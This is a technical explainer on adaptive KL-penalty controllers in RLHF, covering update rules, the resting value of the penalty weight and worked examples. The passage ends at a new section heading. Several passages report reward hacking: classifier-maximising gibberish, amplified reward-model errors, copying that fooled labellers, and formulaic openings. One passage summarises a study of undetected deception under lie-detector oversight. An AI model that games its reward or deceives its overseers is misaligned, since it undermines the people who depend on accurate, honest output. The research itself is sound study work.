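# Adaptive KL Controllers in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback, and How to Recover the Effective Penalty Weight from Training Logs

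## What does the KL penalty do, and why would anyone change its weight during training?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their output. People compare responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which response they would pick, and the language model then trains to write responses that the reward model scores highly. That last stage usually includes a penalty, weighted by a coefficient β, that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this penalty the most popular way to restrain the optimization and says most RLHF implementations use it as of 2026.

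β is constant in most runs, but in some a feedback rule called the adaptive KL controller raises it when the model has moved further than intended and lowers it when the model has moved less. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used such a controller with language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which is still a good introduction to what the penalty is for and why a constant weight gave them trouble.

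### One cycle of training

The language model in training is the policy, and the frozen model it started from is the reference policy. Ziegler and colleagues used a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters. Its tasks were to continue passages from books in a happy or a vividly descriptive style, and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Human labellers saw four candidate outputs at a time and picked the best, and the reward model learned from their picks. Training the policy then meant repeating one cycle:

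1. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model gives each response a number, its score.
3. The training code works out how probable each response is under the policy and under the reference policy, and subtracts a penalty based on the ratio of the two. What remains is the total reward.
4. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, adjusts the policy so that responses with better-than-expected total reward become more likely.

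The style runs went through two million responses in batches of 1,024, or about 1,950 cycles. PPO limits how far the policy moves from one version to the next, but the policy can still drift far from its starting point over thousands of small steps. The penalty in step 3 discourages that drift. The score usually arrives once, at the end of a response, while the penalty is applied at each token, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

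### Measuring the distance in nats

The distance in question is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Take a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, and let a response be a single token. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. After some training, the policy gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. For each token, take the natural logarithm of the policy's probability over the reference's: −0.916 for A, 0 for B, +0.916 for C. Then average these, using the policy's own probabilities as weights:

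0.2 × (−0.916) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.916 = 0.275 nats

The nat is the unit for natural logarithms. A log-ratio of one nat means the policy makes a response about 2.72 times as probable as the reference policy does. A single response can have a negative log-ratio, as A does here, but the divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree.

The log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. Ziegler and colleagues set KL targets of 10 nats for the sentiment task and 6 for the descriptive one, with 24-token responses, so those targets come to about 0.42 and 0.25 nats per token. Computing the KL divergence exactly would require summing over every possible response, which is infeasible. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) describes the usual substitute, which is to average the log-ratio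 over responses sampled from the policy. That average is noisy and can even be negative.

### The objective, and three reasons for the penalty

Write π for the policy, ρ for the reference policy and r for the score. Training maximizes

E[r] − β·KL(π, ρ)

where E[r] is the average score of the policy's responses. Since the divergence is itself an average over those same responses, the code can move the penalty inside the reward and hand the optimizer one number per response:

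R = r − β·log(π/ρ)

Ziegler and colleagues gave three purposes for the KL penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output. It also keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid, since the reward model has to extrapolate on text unlike its training data. In the style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task itself, because the labellers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the output coherent and relevant to the passage.

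They also trained a policy against a sentiment classifier with no penalty, and it produced the same run of exclamation marks and repeated words for quite different passages. The classifier gave this gibberish a mean score of about +8.0, which corresponds to 99.97% confidence that the text was positive. Replacing the penalty with a plain entropy bonus produced different gibberish with about the same score. So, at least on this task, keeping the policy close to a model of natural language mattered more than adding variety.

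Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give another reason for the KL penalty. Without it, the policy that maximizes E[r] puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, even if r captures human preferences perfectly.

### β as a price

With the penalty in place, the best possible policy has an exact form:

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

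Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula multiplies the reference policy's probability of each response by exp(r/β), then rescales. To prove that π* maximizes the objective, we can solve the formula for r and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes β·log Z − β·KL(π, π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is largest when π equals π*.

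Return to the three tokens, with the same reference policy, and let the scores of A, B and C be 0, 1 and 2. The optimal policy for several values of β is then:

| β | Probabilities of A, B, C | Mean score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33, 0.32, 0.35 | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 |
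| 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 2.00 | 1.61 |

Korbak and colleagues describe β as setting how much reward justifies a given departure from the reference policy, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that β "prices movement away from the reference distribution". β is a marginal rate, in units of reward per nat. At the optimum for a given β, a tiny further move would raise the score by β for each nat it added, and the penalty would cancel that gain. In the table, going from β = 1 to β = 0.5 raises the score by about 0.41 and adds 0.59 nats. That is about 0.7 per nat, which lies between the two values of β, as expected.

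A training run may stop well short of this optimum. On the sentiment task, Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the optimal policy by sampling. They found a significant gap between it and the trained policy after two million responses, and longer training closed most of that gap.

### Why a bare β means little

Whether a penalty weight of 0.1 per nat is high or low depends on the scale of the rewards, because the optimal policy depends on r and β only through the ratio r/β. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) expresses this in terms of log-probabilities: relative to the reference policy, training shifts the log-probability gap between two responses by their difference in reward divided by β. Doubling every reward therefore halves the effective penalty weight unless β is doubled too.

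The unit of reward is largely a convention. Human choices only show differences between responses, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the reward model's predictions about which response people will choose. The spread of the scores depends on how the model fitted its data and on any rescaling afterwards. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's outputs. They fixed β at 0.1 for news summaries, so each nat of KL divergence lowered the reward by a tenth of a standard deviation of those scores. They used 0.03 for Reddit posts.

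Other work measures reward in different units. In *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*, Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict how long people look at each word, using the negative squared prediction error as the reward. Switching the unit of time from seconds to milliseconds multiplies every squared error by a million, so the KL coefficient would have to grow by the same factor to leave the trade-off unchanged.

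The meaning of β also varies between papers. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) multiplies the reward by 1 − β and the KL divergence by β, so the penalty's effective weight relative to the reward is β/(1 − β). *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) both use β for the reciprocal of the penalty weight, so a larger β means a weaker penalty. Rescaling inside the training code can also change the effective weight.

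### Reward hacking and the independent evaluator

Reward hacking means raising the training reward through behaviour that does not serve what the reward was meant to measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly defines it as improving a measured objective by exploiting its omissions or artifacts. The gibberish that scored +8.0 is a clear example.

This can happen even with a good reward model. Adapting an example from Dandapanthula and colleagues, suppose the reward model is wrong about only one in a thousand of the reference policy's responses, and scores those bad responses one unit above the rest. The error is hard to notice in ordinary samples, but the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a bad response by exp(1/β). At β = 0.2, bad responses make up 13% of its output. Halving β to 0.1 raises that to 96%, at a KL divergence of about 6.4 nats, which is within the range of targets that Ziegler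 and colleagues chose.

The training reward cannot reveal this, since it goes up in either case. Detecting it takes an independent evaluator: a judge or measure of quality that plays no part in training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, built one artificially. They let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human labellers, trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices, and optimized policies against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score went on climbing. For reinforcement learning, they could fit the gold score as

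gold score = d·(a − b·log d), with d = √KL

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The curve has a peak, at d = exp(a/b − 1), so for a given proxy there is a divergence beyond which further training does harm. Policies of two different sizes peaked at almost the same divergence.

Evaluators vary in independence and quality. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks training rewards against the unanimous verdict of three frontier models from different developers, and treats that panel as a stronger reference rather than as the truth. In the study by Ziegler and colleagues, labellers preferred the trained model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, yet the model copied whole sentences from the source in 71% of cases. The researchers suspected that labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy, in which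 case asking the same labellers to evaluate the result could not expose the shortcut.

The evidence that the KL penalty prevents reward hacking is less favourable than the usual account suggests. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimization at a given divergence, but Gao and colleagues measured nearly the opposite. At a given divergence, their runs with a penalty had higher proxy scores and no measurable gain in gold score, so the gap between the two was wider. In their runs, the penalty acted like early stopping. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to their settings. If it holds, the penalty protects against reward hacking by limiting how far the policy moves from the reference model, and a run's final divergence matters more than the β used to reach it.

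### Same β, different divergence

A constant β does not determine a run's final KL divergence. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, "making them hard to compare". They do not explain why, but one plausible reason is that the runs stopped at different points short of the optimum.

The problem persists with newer algorithms. Amini and colleagues used a more recent method than PPO to train GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, and ran the same RLHF set-up five times. With the standard sampling estimate of the penalty's gradient, both the average reward and the divergence varied widely between runs. A less noisy estimate of the same gradient made the runs much more consistent, so noise in the gradient estimate seems to account for a good part of the variation.

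In the 2019 experiments, policies that moved further from the reference policy earned higher rewards but wrote less natural text. If one run ends at a KL divergence of 6 nats and another at 12, the second will probably score higher even if its reward model and data are no better. To compare the two fairly, a researcher has to hold the divergence equal.

The controller's original purpose was to reach a chosen KL divergence. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues set a target and used a rule to adjust β after each batch to reach it. Lambert gives the same rationale in *Lecture 10*: runs with different seeds end up at the same KL. The drawback is that β is no longer fixed. Two runs can both have a KL of 10 nats while β is 0.05 in one and 0.2 in the other, and in a single run of 1,950 batches β can change almost as many times. The total reward in the log can then rise or fall because the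 policy's behaviour changed, or only because β did.

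## How does the 2019 target-KL controller work, step by step?

Two years before Ziegler and colleagues applied an adaptive KL penalty to language models, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) described a simpler version in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, the paper that introduced PPO. They wanted the penalty to keep any single update from changing the policy too much. But one value of the penalty weight β rarely suits different problems, or even a whole run, because conditions change as the policy learns. So they tried a rule that adjusts β after every update.

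### The 2017 rule: halve or double

After each update, the training code measures the KL divergence d between the old policy and the new one, and compares it with a target:

- If d is below the target divided by 1.5, halve β.
- If d is above the target times 1.5, double β.
- Otherwise, leave β alone.

The new β applies to the next update. With a target of 0.01 nats, β does not change as long as d is between 0.0067 and 0.015. Schulman and colleagues chose the numbers 1.5 and 2 heuristically and reported that the method is not very sensitive to them. The starting β also mattered little because the rule corrects it quickly; ten consecutive doublings multiply β by 1,024.

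"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" tested the adaptive KL penalty on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores rescaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Average scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.74 with the adaptive penalty, depending on the target KL, and from 0.62 to 0.72 with fixed penalties. Adapting the penalty weight β therefore gained little over choosing a good constant. Clipping the probability ratio between the new and old policies scored 0.82 at its best setting, and it became the standard form of PPO.

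RLlib, the reinforcement learning library of the Ray project, uses different thresholds. It multiplies β by 1.5 when d exceeds twice the target, and halves β when d falls below half the target. In *Diffrences between the PPO implementation and the origonal PPO paper*, a thread on Ray's forum, a developer calls the discrepancy marginal and advises against fixing it, since a change could break users' tuned settings. That advice is probably right for training, but the discrepancy matters more when working out past values of β from a log, because a d of 1.8 times the target doubles β under the published rule and leaves it unchanged in RLlib.

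The 2017 rule controls the size of each update but doesn't limit the total distance from the starting policy. Suppose each update shifts a Gaussian of fixed width in the same direction and exactly meets a target of 0.01 nats. Divergence grows with the square of the distance, so after 30 updates the policy is 9 nats from where it started. A controller meant to keep a language model near its starting point therefore has to measure divergence from that point.

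### The 2019 rule

Ziegler and colleagues measured the divergence from the fixed reference policy ρ. After batch t, their controller computes a relative error, clips it to the range from −0.2 to 0.2, and multiplies β by a number close to 1:

e_t = clip((KL(π_t, ρ) − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)

β_{t+1} = β_t·(1 + K·e_t), with K = 0.1

Take a target of 6 nats and a current β of 0.15. The next β depends on the measured divergence as follows:

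| Measured KL (nats) | Relative error | After clipping | β multiplied by | Next β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | −0.2 | 0.98 | 0.1470 |
| 5.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.99 | 0.1485 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.1500 |
| 6.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.1515 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.02 | 0.1530 |
| 60 | 9.0 | 0.2 | 1.02 | 0.1530 |

Outside the band from 4.8 to 7.2 nats, the controller is saturated, meaning that β changes at its maximum rate regardless of the size of the error. A policy at 60 nats gets the same correction as a policy at 9 nats. Without the clip, a single batch at 60 nats would nearly double β, and each batch at zero divergence would reduce β by 10%.

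The 2017 and 2019 rules are easy to confuse. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a careful reproduction of the 2019 code, describes the controller as tracking divergence from the "previous policy". The formula by Ziegler and colleagues uses the reference policy instead. So does PyTorch's documentation of the same controller, which says that a lower coefficient lets the model move further from the reference model.

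### The released code and the horizon

The released code has no K in it. As Hugging Face quotes it, the code multiplies the clipped error by a step count and divides by a setting called the horizon, which is 10,000. If the step count is the number of responses in a batch, the paper's batches of 1,024 give

K = 1,024 / 10,000 ≈ 0.1

which matches the published value.

With K = 0.1 and the error clipped at 0.2, β can change by at most 2% per update. Doubling it therefore takes at least about 35 updates (1.02^35 ≈ 2.00), and halving it takes about 34. A tenfold rise takes at least about 116 updates, compared with as few as four under the 2017 rule. A style run had about 1,950 updates, so β could reach almost any value over a whole run, but it could change by less than a factor of two within 30 updates.

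Because K scales with the batch size, the speed limit applies per response. At that limit, doubling β takes about 35,000 responses in batches of any ordinary size. The released settings appear in a patch in *Preference learning for ABC music generation* (gwern, 2019), which adapts the code to compose folk tunes in a text notation called ABC. The lines that the patch replaced specify batches of 512 responses and a million responses in all, half the paper's figures. So in the released code K was about 0.05, and β could change by about 1% per update and double in 68 updates. The patch cuts the batch size to 18 but leaves the horizon unchanged, which lowers K to 0.0018 and raises the doubling time to more than 1,900 updates. RL4LMs, a later library, fixes K at 0.1 whatever the batch size, so small batches make its controller faster per response.

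### The settings in 2019

Ziegler and colleagues used the controller for the two style tasks and kept β constant for summarization. The sentiment target was 10 nats in the main experiments and 8 nats in test runs with an artificial sentiment reward and a smaller model. Hugging Face lists a target of 6 nats and a starting β of 0.15 for both style tasks. The public code only works with the smaller model, so its settings may differ from those of the main experiments.

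These targets apply to a whole response, so they are hard to reuse for responses of other lengths. In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, gwern's tunes were 256 tokens long, compared with 24 for the book passages, so a target of 6 nats allowed only 0.023 nats per token instead of 0.25. gwern reports that the penalty seemed far too harsh and effectively stopped the model from exploring. gwern then raised the target to 25 nats, or about 0.1 per token, and lowered the starting β to 0.02. gwern does not mention response length as the cause, but a target more than ten times tighter per token would explain much of the problem.

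### A proportional rule that integrates

Ziegler and colleagues call their rule a "log-space proportional controller". In one sense the name fits, because the change in log β is proportional to the error (inside the clip). But in control engineering a proportional controller sets its output, rather than the change in its output, in proportion to the current error. Applied to log β, that would be

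log β_t = log β_0 + K·e_t

Under this rule, β returns to its starting value whenever the error returns to zero. With K = 0.1 and the clip at 0.2, β could never move more than 2% from that value.

The 2019 rule adds each correction to all the earlier ones. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that log(1 + z) is close to z when z is small, gives

log β_t ≈ log β_0 + K·(e_0 + e_1 + … + e_{t−1})

So β depends on the sum of every past error. That makes the rule an integral controller, or integrator, on log β. (Controllers that combine proportional, integral and derivative terms, known as PID controllers, reached penalty weights in 2020, by Lambert's account.)

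An integrator can move β as far as the target requires and settles only when the errors average zero, so it can bring runs with different seeds to the same KL. However, the errors being averaged are clipped, so the mean KL can be somewhat off target. Suppose one batch in ten measures 12 nats, twice the target of 6. Its error is clipped to 0.2, and the other nine batches need an error of only −0.022 each to balance it, which puts them at 5.87 nats. β is then stable on average, but the mean KL is 6.5 nats.

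The dependence on past errors also has a drawback, because a long period with KL below target leaves β low until an equally large sum of errors above target brings it back up.

### Where β comes to rest

If the run is long enough for the policy to reach its optimum and for β to stop changing, β settles at the value where the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference equals the target. The optimal policy for a given β multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescales them to sum to 1.

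*Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) derives how the score and the divergence of such a policy change with the strength of the tilt. Write λ for 1/β, and let A(λ) be the logarithm of the average of exp(λr) over the reference policy's responses. Then, for the optimal policy,

E[r] = A′(λ)

KL = λ·A′(λ) − A(λ)

Differentiating both with respect to λ, and using the fact that A″(λ) is the variance of r under the optimal policy, gives

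dE[r]/dλ = Var(r)

dKL/dλ = λ·Var(r)

Dividing the first by the second leaves

dE[r]/dKL = 1/λ = β

The resting β therefore equals the marginal reward per nat of divergence at the target. With many prompts, both derivatives are averaged over prompts, and their ratio is the same. Dymetman (2026) derives the underlying relationship differently in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, by showing that the divergence is the Legendre dual of A. This means that the curve of divergence against average score has slope 1/β at each point.

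The second derivative also shows that only one β puts the optimal policy on target, because KL rises steadily with λ as long as the scores vary. In the three-token example with scores 0, 1 and 2, a target of 0.92 nats would bring β to 0.5. A target above 1.61 nats would be impossible to reach, since even a policy that always picks the best token is only 1.61 nats from the reference. The error would then stay negative, and β would shrink towards zero throughout training.

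Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, formulates alignment as maximizing the reward subject to a limit on the divergence. The solution is the same tilted policy, and its penalty weight is the Lagrange multiplier, the value at which the divergence exactly meets the limit. The controller finds that value by trial and correction during training.

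Real runs meet these conditions only roughly. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, 2026) computed the best achievable reward at each KL divergence for a safety task and a summarization task, and PPO fell well short of it on both. A controller can hold such a policy at the target KL while the score is still improving. The resting β then describes the trade-off near the policy training has reached, which may differ from the slope of the curve of best achievable reward against KL.

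### A worked case: Gaussian rewards

If the reference policy's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the resting β has a simple formula. Multiplying a normal distribution by exp(r/β) moves its mean up by σ²/β and leaves its spread unchanged. The divergence between two normal distributions with equal spread is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ², so

KL = σ²/(2β²)

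and solving for β gives

β = σ/√(2·KL_target)

For σ = 1, β is 1/√12, or 0.29, at a target of 6 nats and 0.22 at 10 nats. The policy's average score rises by σ²/β, which is 3.46 standard deviations at 6 nats and 4.47 at 10. This matches a general result by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, who prove that the gain in score at the optimum is β times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. At the 6-nat target both divergences are 6 nats, so the gain is 2 × 6/√12, or 3.46. Mroueh proves that the gain cannot exceed √(2σ²·KL) for rewards whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, and the Gaussian case reaches that limit.

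Setting σ to 1 matches the normalized scores that Ziegler and colleagues used, but their variance is measured across prompts as well as responses, and some prompts score higher than others whatever the policy writes. The policy can raise its score only through differences between responses to the same prompt. If those differences account for half the variance, the relevant σ is 0.71, and the resting β at 6 nats falls to 0.20.

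The Gaussian assumption also quickly becomes less reliable as the divergence grows. For news summaries, with β fixed at 0.1, the formula predicts a divergence of 50 nats and an average score 10 standard deviations above the reference policy's. For Reddit posts, with β fixed at 0.03, it predicts more than 550 nats. If scores level off well before that point, the divergence at the same β will be smaller, and the runs may also stop before reaching the optimum. So 0.29 is best treated as a rough guide to the size of β at a target of a few nats.

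### Doubling the reward

Doubling every score doubles σ in the Gaussian formula, so the resting β at 6 nats rises from 0.29 to 0.58. The divergence stays at 6 nats, and the optimal policy doesn't change because r/β is the same as before. The same argument works for any score distribution.

With a fixed β, doubling the scores quadruples the divergence, from 6 nats to 24, because KL = σ²/(2β²). A controller instead changes β to compensate for the new reward scale, which takes at least 35 updates. In the runs that collected new labels during training, Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times. Without normalization, a controller would have had to find a new β after each retraining.

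### A run from start to finish

We can also use the Gaussian case to show how β reaches its resting value. Let σ = 1, and let x be the policy's gain in average score, so that its divergence is x²/2. The objective is x − β·x²/2, and its slope is 1 − βx. Let each training update move x by 0.05 times that slope, where 0.05 is an arbitrary learning rate. The controller has a target of 6 nats, K = 0.1 and a starting β of 0.15, and the policy starts identical to the reference.

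| Update | KL (nats) | β |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 35 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 77 | 6 | 0.03 |
| 120 | 13 | 0.07 |
| 162 | 17 | 0.17 |
| 200 | 13 | 0.36 |
| 230 | 6 | 0.62 |
| 260 | 4 | 0.36 |
| At rest | 6 | 0.29 |

The starting β of 0.15 is already too low for this target, because the optimal policy at that β is 22 nats from the reference. The controller still lowers β for the first 77 updates, because it responds only to the current divergence, which stays below target until the policy has had time to move. For about the first 69 of those updates, the controller is saturated and β falls by 2% each time.

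When the divergence reaches 6 nats, the error is zero but β is only 0.03, about a ninth of the value needed to hold the policy there, so the divergence keeps rising. β then climbs by 2% per update, and the divergence peaks at about 17 nats, nearly three times the target, before the penalty is strong enough to bring it down. When the divergence returns to 6 nats, β is more than twice the value needed to hold it there, so the divergence falls below the target. Each later swing is smaller, and both quantities settle over the next few hundred updates.

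The first overshoot follows from the sum of the errors. Even at the maximum rate, β needs more than 100 updates with the divergence above target to rise from 0.03 to 0.29. Starting β at its resting value of 0.29 would not prevent an overshoot, because the errors over the whole run would then have to add up to zero, and since the early ones are all negative, later ones would have to be positive. To avoid overshooting, a run needs a β that starts well above its resting value, or a policy that reaches the target before β falls far.

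Real runs can overshoot by this much. When Hugging Face trained a larger GPT-2 model on the sentiment task, with a listed target of 6 nats, the divergence in one seed reached 17.5 nats, which is close to the 17 above only by coincidence. Hugging Face attributes such spikes to PyTorch's version of the Adam optimizer, which made the first policy updates much more aggressive than in the original code. By one measure, the policy had changed about six times as much after two passes over the first batch. They did not test how much the falling β contributed, but because β could change by at most 1 or 2% per update, the controller could do little to contain a fast-moving policy.

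## What came after the 2019 controller, and who still changes the weight during a run?

The 2019 rule changes β slowly and tends to overshoot its target. Some later methods still adjust β based on the measured KL divergence but respond faster. Others use a different signal, such as the share of correct answers in a batch. Most large training runs have gone back to a constant weight or dropped the penalty.

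### A faster response to the measured KL

If we treat the KL target as a limit δ on the divergence, β is the Lagrange multiplier of that limit. The textbook way to find it is to adjust β after each batch in proportion to the excess or shortfall:

β_{t+1} = max(0, β_t + η·(KL_t − δ))

where η is a step size. This is an integrator too, though on β instead of log β, so it tends to overshoot for the same reason as the 2019 rule. The standard remedy in control engineering is to add a proportional term, which responds to the current error, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the measurement is changing. The result is a PID controller. Lambert traces its use on penalty multipliers to a 2020 paper by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, *Responsive safety in reinforcement learning by PID Lagrangian methods*.

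Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, applied the idea to language models. They wanted to know whether using a lie detector during preference labelling makes the trained model more honest, and they compared models from 0.6 billion to 405 billion parameters. A fixed β gives different divergences at different model sizes, which would have muddied the comparison. So they set a target of 0.15 nats and let a PID controller choose β. With their settings, the standard PID formula is

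β_t = max(0.05, 5·e_t + 0.01·(e_1 + … + e_t) + 50·d_t)

Here e_t is the measured KL minus 0.15, and d_t is a smoothed measure of how fast the KL is rising. The floor of 0.05 stops the penalty from vanishing when the KL dips below target, and the first batch also uses 0.05.

The proportional term accounts for most of the change in β. A KL of 0.17 adds 0.10 to β in the same batch, and a KL of 0.30 adds 0.75. Under the 2019 rule, a KL of twice the target would raise β by 2%.

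The derivative term needs more care because the KL measured on a single batch is noisy. Suppose the true divergence is steady but the measurements alternate between 0.14 and 0.16. If the code replaced decreases with zero before averaging, the average change would be 0.01 per batch, and the gain of 50 would add 0.5 to β purely because of noise. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore average the changes first, with a decay of 0.99, and then replace negative averages with zero. In this example, noise then adds at most about 0.005 to β. They report that the KL followed the target without oscillation or overshoot.

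A controller this quick can produce extreme values of β. In five runs of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which differed in how many lies the detector caught, each run's median β was between 0.09 and 0.20. In four of the runs, β never went above 0.47. In the fifth, it ranged from 0.05 to 7.76, with a median of 0.13. With these gains, a jump in the KL to about ten times the target would be enough to produce 7.76 in one batch. The 2019 rule would have needed more than 200 batches to raise β that far from 0.13. So a single value of β from a PID run is a poor guide to the policy's settled trade-off between reward and divergence.

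The proportional term also leaves the KL slightly above target, because it contributes nothing when the error is zero. Suppose it takes a β of 0.12 to keep the policy where it is. The integral term would reach that alone only after the errors summed to 12 nats. These runs lasted about 430 batches (half a pass through 55,065 prompts, 64 at a time). With a constant excess e, β after n batches is e·(5 + 0.01·n), so a β of 0.12 halfway through the run requires an excess of about 0.017. The KL would then be about 0.167 instead of 0.15, which is close enough for most purposes.

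PID gains also depend on the scale of the reward. If every reward doubles, the β needed to hold the policy at a given KL doubles. The excess KL then doubles too, unless someone doubles the gains. The 2019 rule avoids this because it multiplies β by a factor that depends only on the KL.

### Did controlling the KL change the results?

Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated their baseline Llama runs with a fixed β. Without the controller, the final KL differed between model sizes and was larger when the detector missed more lies, because undetected lies earned more reward per nat of divergence. The rates of undetected deception were still very close to those in the runs with the controller. The controller made the runs easier to compare, but it doesn't seem to have affected the main finding.

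They had chosen 0.15 partly to avoid reward hacking, and they checked for it by asking GPT-4o to rate batches of responses for odd tokens and formulaic style. The Llama models had only mild habits, such as opening with "Certainly". But nearly all responses from the smallest Qwen model (0.6 billion parameters) began with "Unfortunately", and many were truthful. The researchers suggest that this model had learned a style that earned high rewards regardless of content. A KL target limits how far a policy can move, but a short stock phrase adds little divergence, so a policy can adopt one and still meet the target.

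In *Pixelis*, Zhou (2026) uses PID control on an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and videos with tools such as zoom and text recognition. During reinforcement learning, the controller keeps the average KL from the supervised model near 0.15 per token, which is somewhat tighter than the 2019 style targets.

The same model continues to learn at test time, without labels. In that phase β keeps the KL per token between 0.10 and 0.20, but the reference is now a moving average of the policy. Like the 2017 PPO rule, this limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can move from the original model. Zhou reports that without the safety control the KL rose above 0.4 and accuracy collapsed. This is good evidence for some control over drift, but it doesn't show that an adaptive β works better than a well-chosen constant.

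### Batch accuracy as the signal

Other methods change β without a target KL. Several are used in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether an answer is correct. A common algorithm there is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

Lin, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *EXPO*, set the penalty weight from a, the fraction of correct answers in the current batch:

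β = 0.02·(tanh(a) + 1)/2

This gives a β of 0.010 when every answer is wrong, 0.0146 when half are right and 0.0176 when all are right. Two batches with the same accuracy get the same β wherever they fall in the run. The argument for the rule is that there is little reason to keep a model that fails most problems near a reference policy that probably fails them too, whereas drifting could make a successful model worse.

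The evidence for the rule is thin. Lin and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model on six mathematics benchmarks, counting a question as solved if at least one of 32 attempts was correct. The adaptive β alone raised the average score from 74.04% to 75.16%. All of that gain came from AIME 2025, where the score rose from 63.33% to 73.33%, or three more questions out of 30. Scores fell slightly on three of the other five benchmarks and did not change on two. When the method also favoured questions of medium difficulty, adding the adaptive β raised the average by only 0.41 points.

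Any gain might also have a simpler cause, a weaker penalty rather than adaptation. The adaptive β is always at least 12% below the fixed value of 0.02 used for comparison. A run with β fixed at about 0.015 would test whether a weaker penalty alone helps as much.

### The sign of the reward

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) changes the penalty weight because the scale of its reward is unknown. The method trains a small model with reinforcement learning, then trains a larger model using a reward for each token equal to the change in the token's log-probability in the small model. According to the formula for the optimal policy, this change, or log-ratio, equals the small model's original reward divided by the β used in its training, up to a constant for each prompt. The reward and β cannot be separated using the small model's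 checkpoints from before and after training, so nobody can tell in advance what penalty weight would suit the larger model.

Their controller therefore uses only the sign of the average reward. Write α for the penalty weight and r̄ for the average reward in a batch:

α_{t+1} = clip(α_t·(1 + 0.01·sign(r̄_t)), 0.5, 2.5)

The weight rises by 1% when the average is positive and falls by 1% when it is negative, regardless of the average's size, so the controller is in effect always saturated. Going from the lower bound to the upper one takes at least 162 batches.

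A positive average reward means the larger model is producing tokens that reinforcement learning made more likely in the small one. The rule then strengthens the penalty to keep the larger model from favoring those tokens too strongly. A negative average weakens the penalty, so that the larger model can move away from tokens that training made less likely. The implied target is an average reward of zero. The rule doesn't use the divergence, which can therefore settle at any value.

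When Feng and colleagues tried fixed weights, the best value varied between model pairs, and a higher reward sometimes came with lower accuracy on held-out problems. They think a large reward can mean that the policy is producing text to which both versions of the small model assign low probability, where the log-ratio is large but unreliable. With the controller, the average reward moved towards zero after an initial correction. They base their case for the controller on this behaviour and do not claim that it beats the best fixed weight for every pair.

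### A weight that falls as the policy moves away

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, use a rule that works in the opposite direction from a target-KL controller. Their training objective penalizes the square of each response's log-ratio, with the weight

κ = β / (Q + ε)

where Q is a percentile of the absolute log-ratios in the current batch and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. As the policy moves away from the reference, Q grows and κ shrinks.

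The total penalty still grows with distance, but more slowly than it would with a fixed weight. If every log-ratio doubles, the squares quadruple and the weight halves, so the penalty doubles. If the code treats κ as a constant within each update, the slope of the penalty for a response with log-ratio z is 2βz/Q, which stays close to 2β for a typical response however far the policy has moved. With an ordinary squared penalty, the slope would increase with distance. Sahoo and colleagues wanted a penalty that does not depend on the overall size of the divergence, and this rule provides one. Under this rule, κ can fall in a log without anyone having decided to loosen the penalty.

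### A separate β for each example

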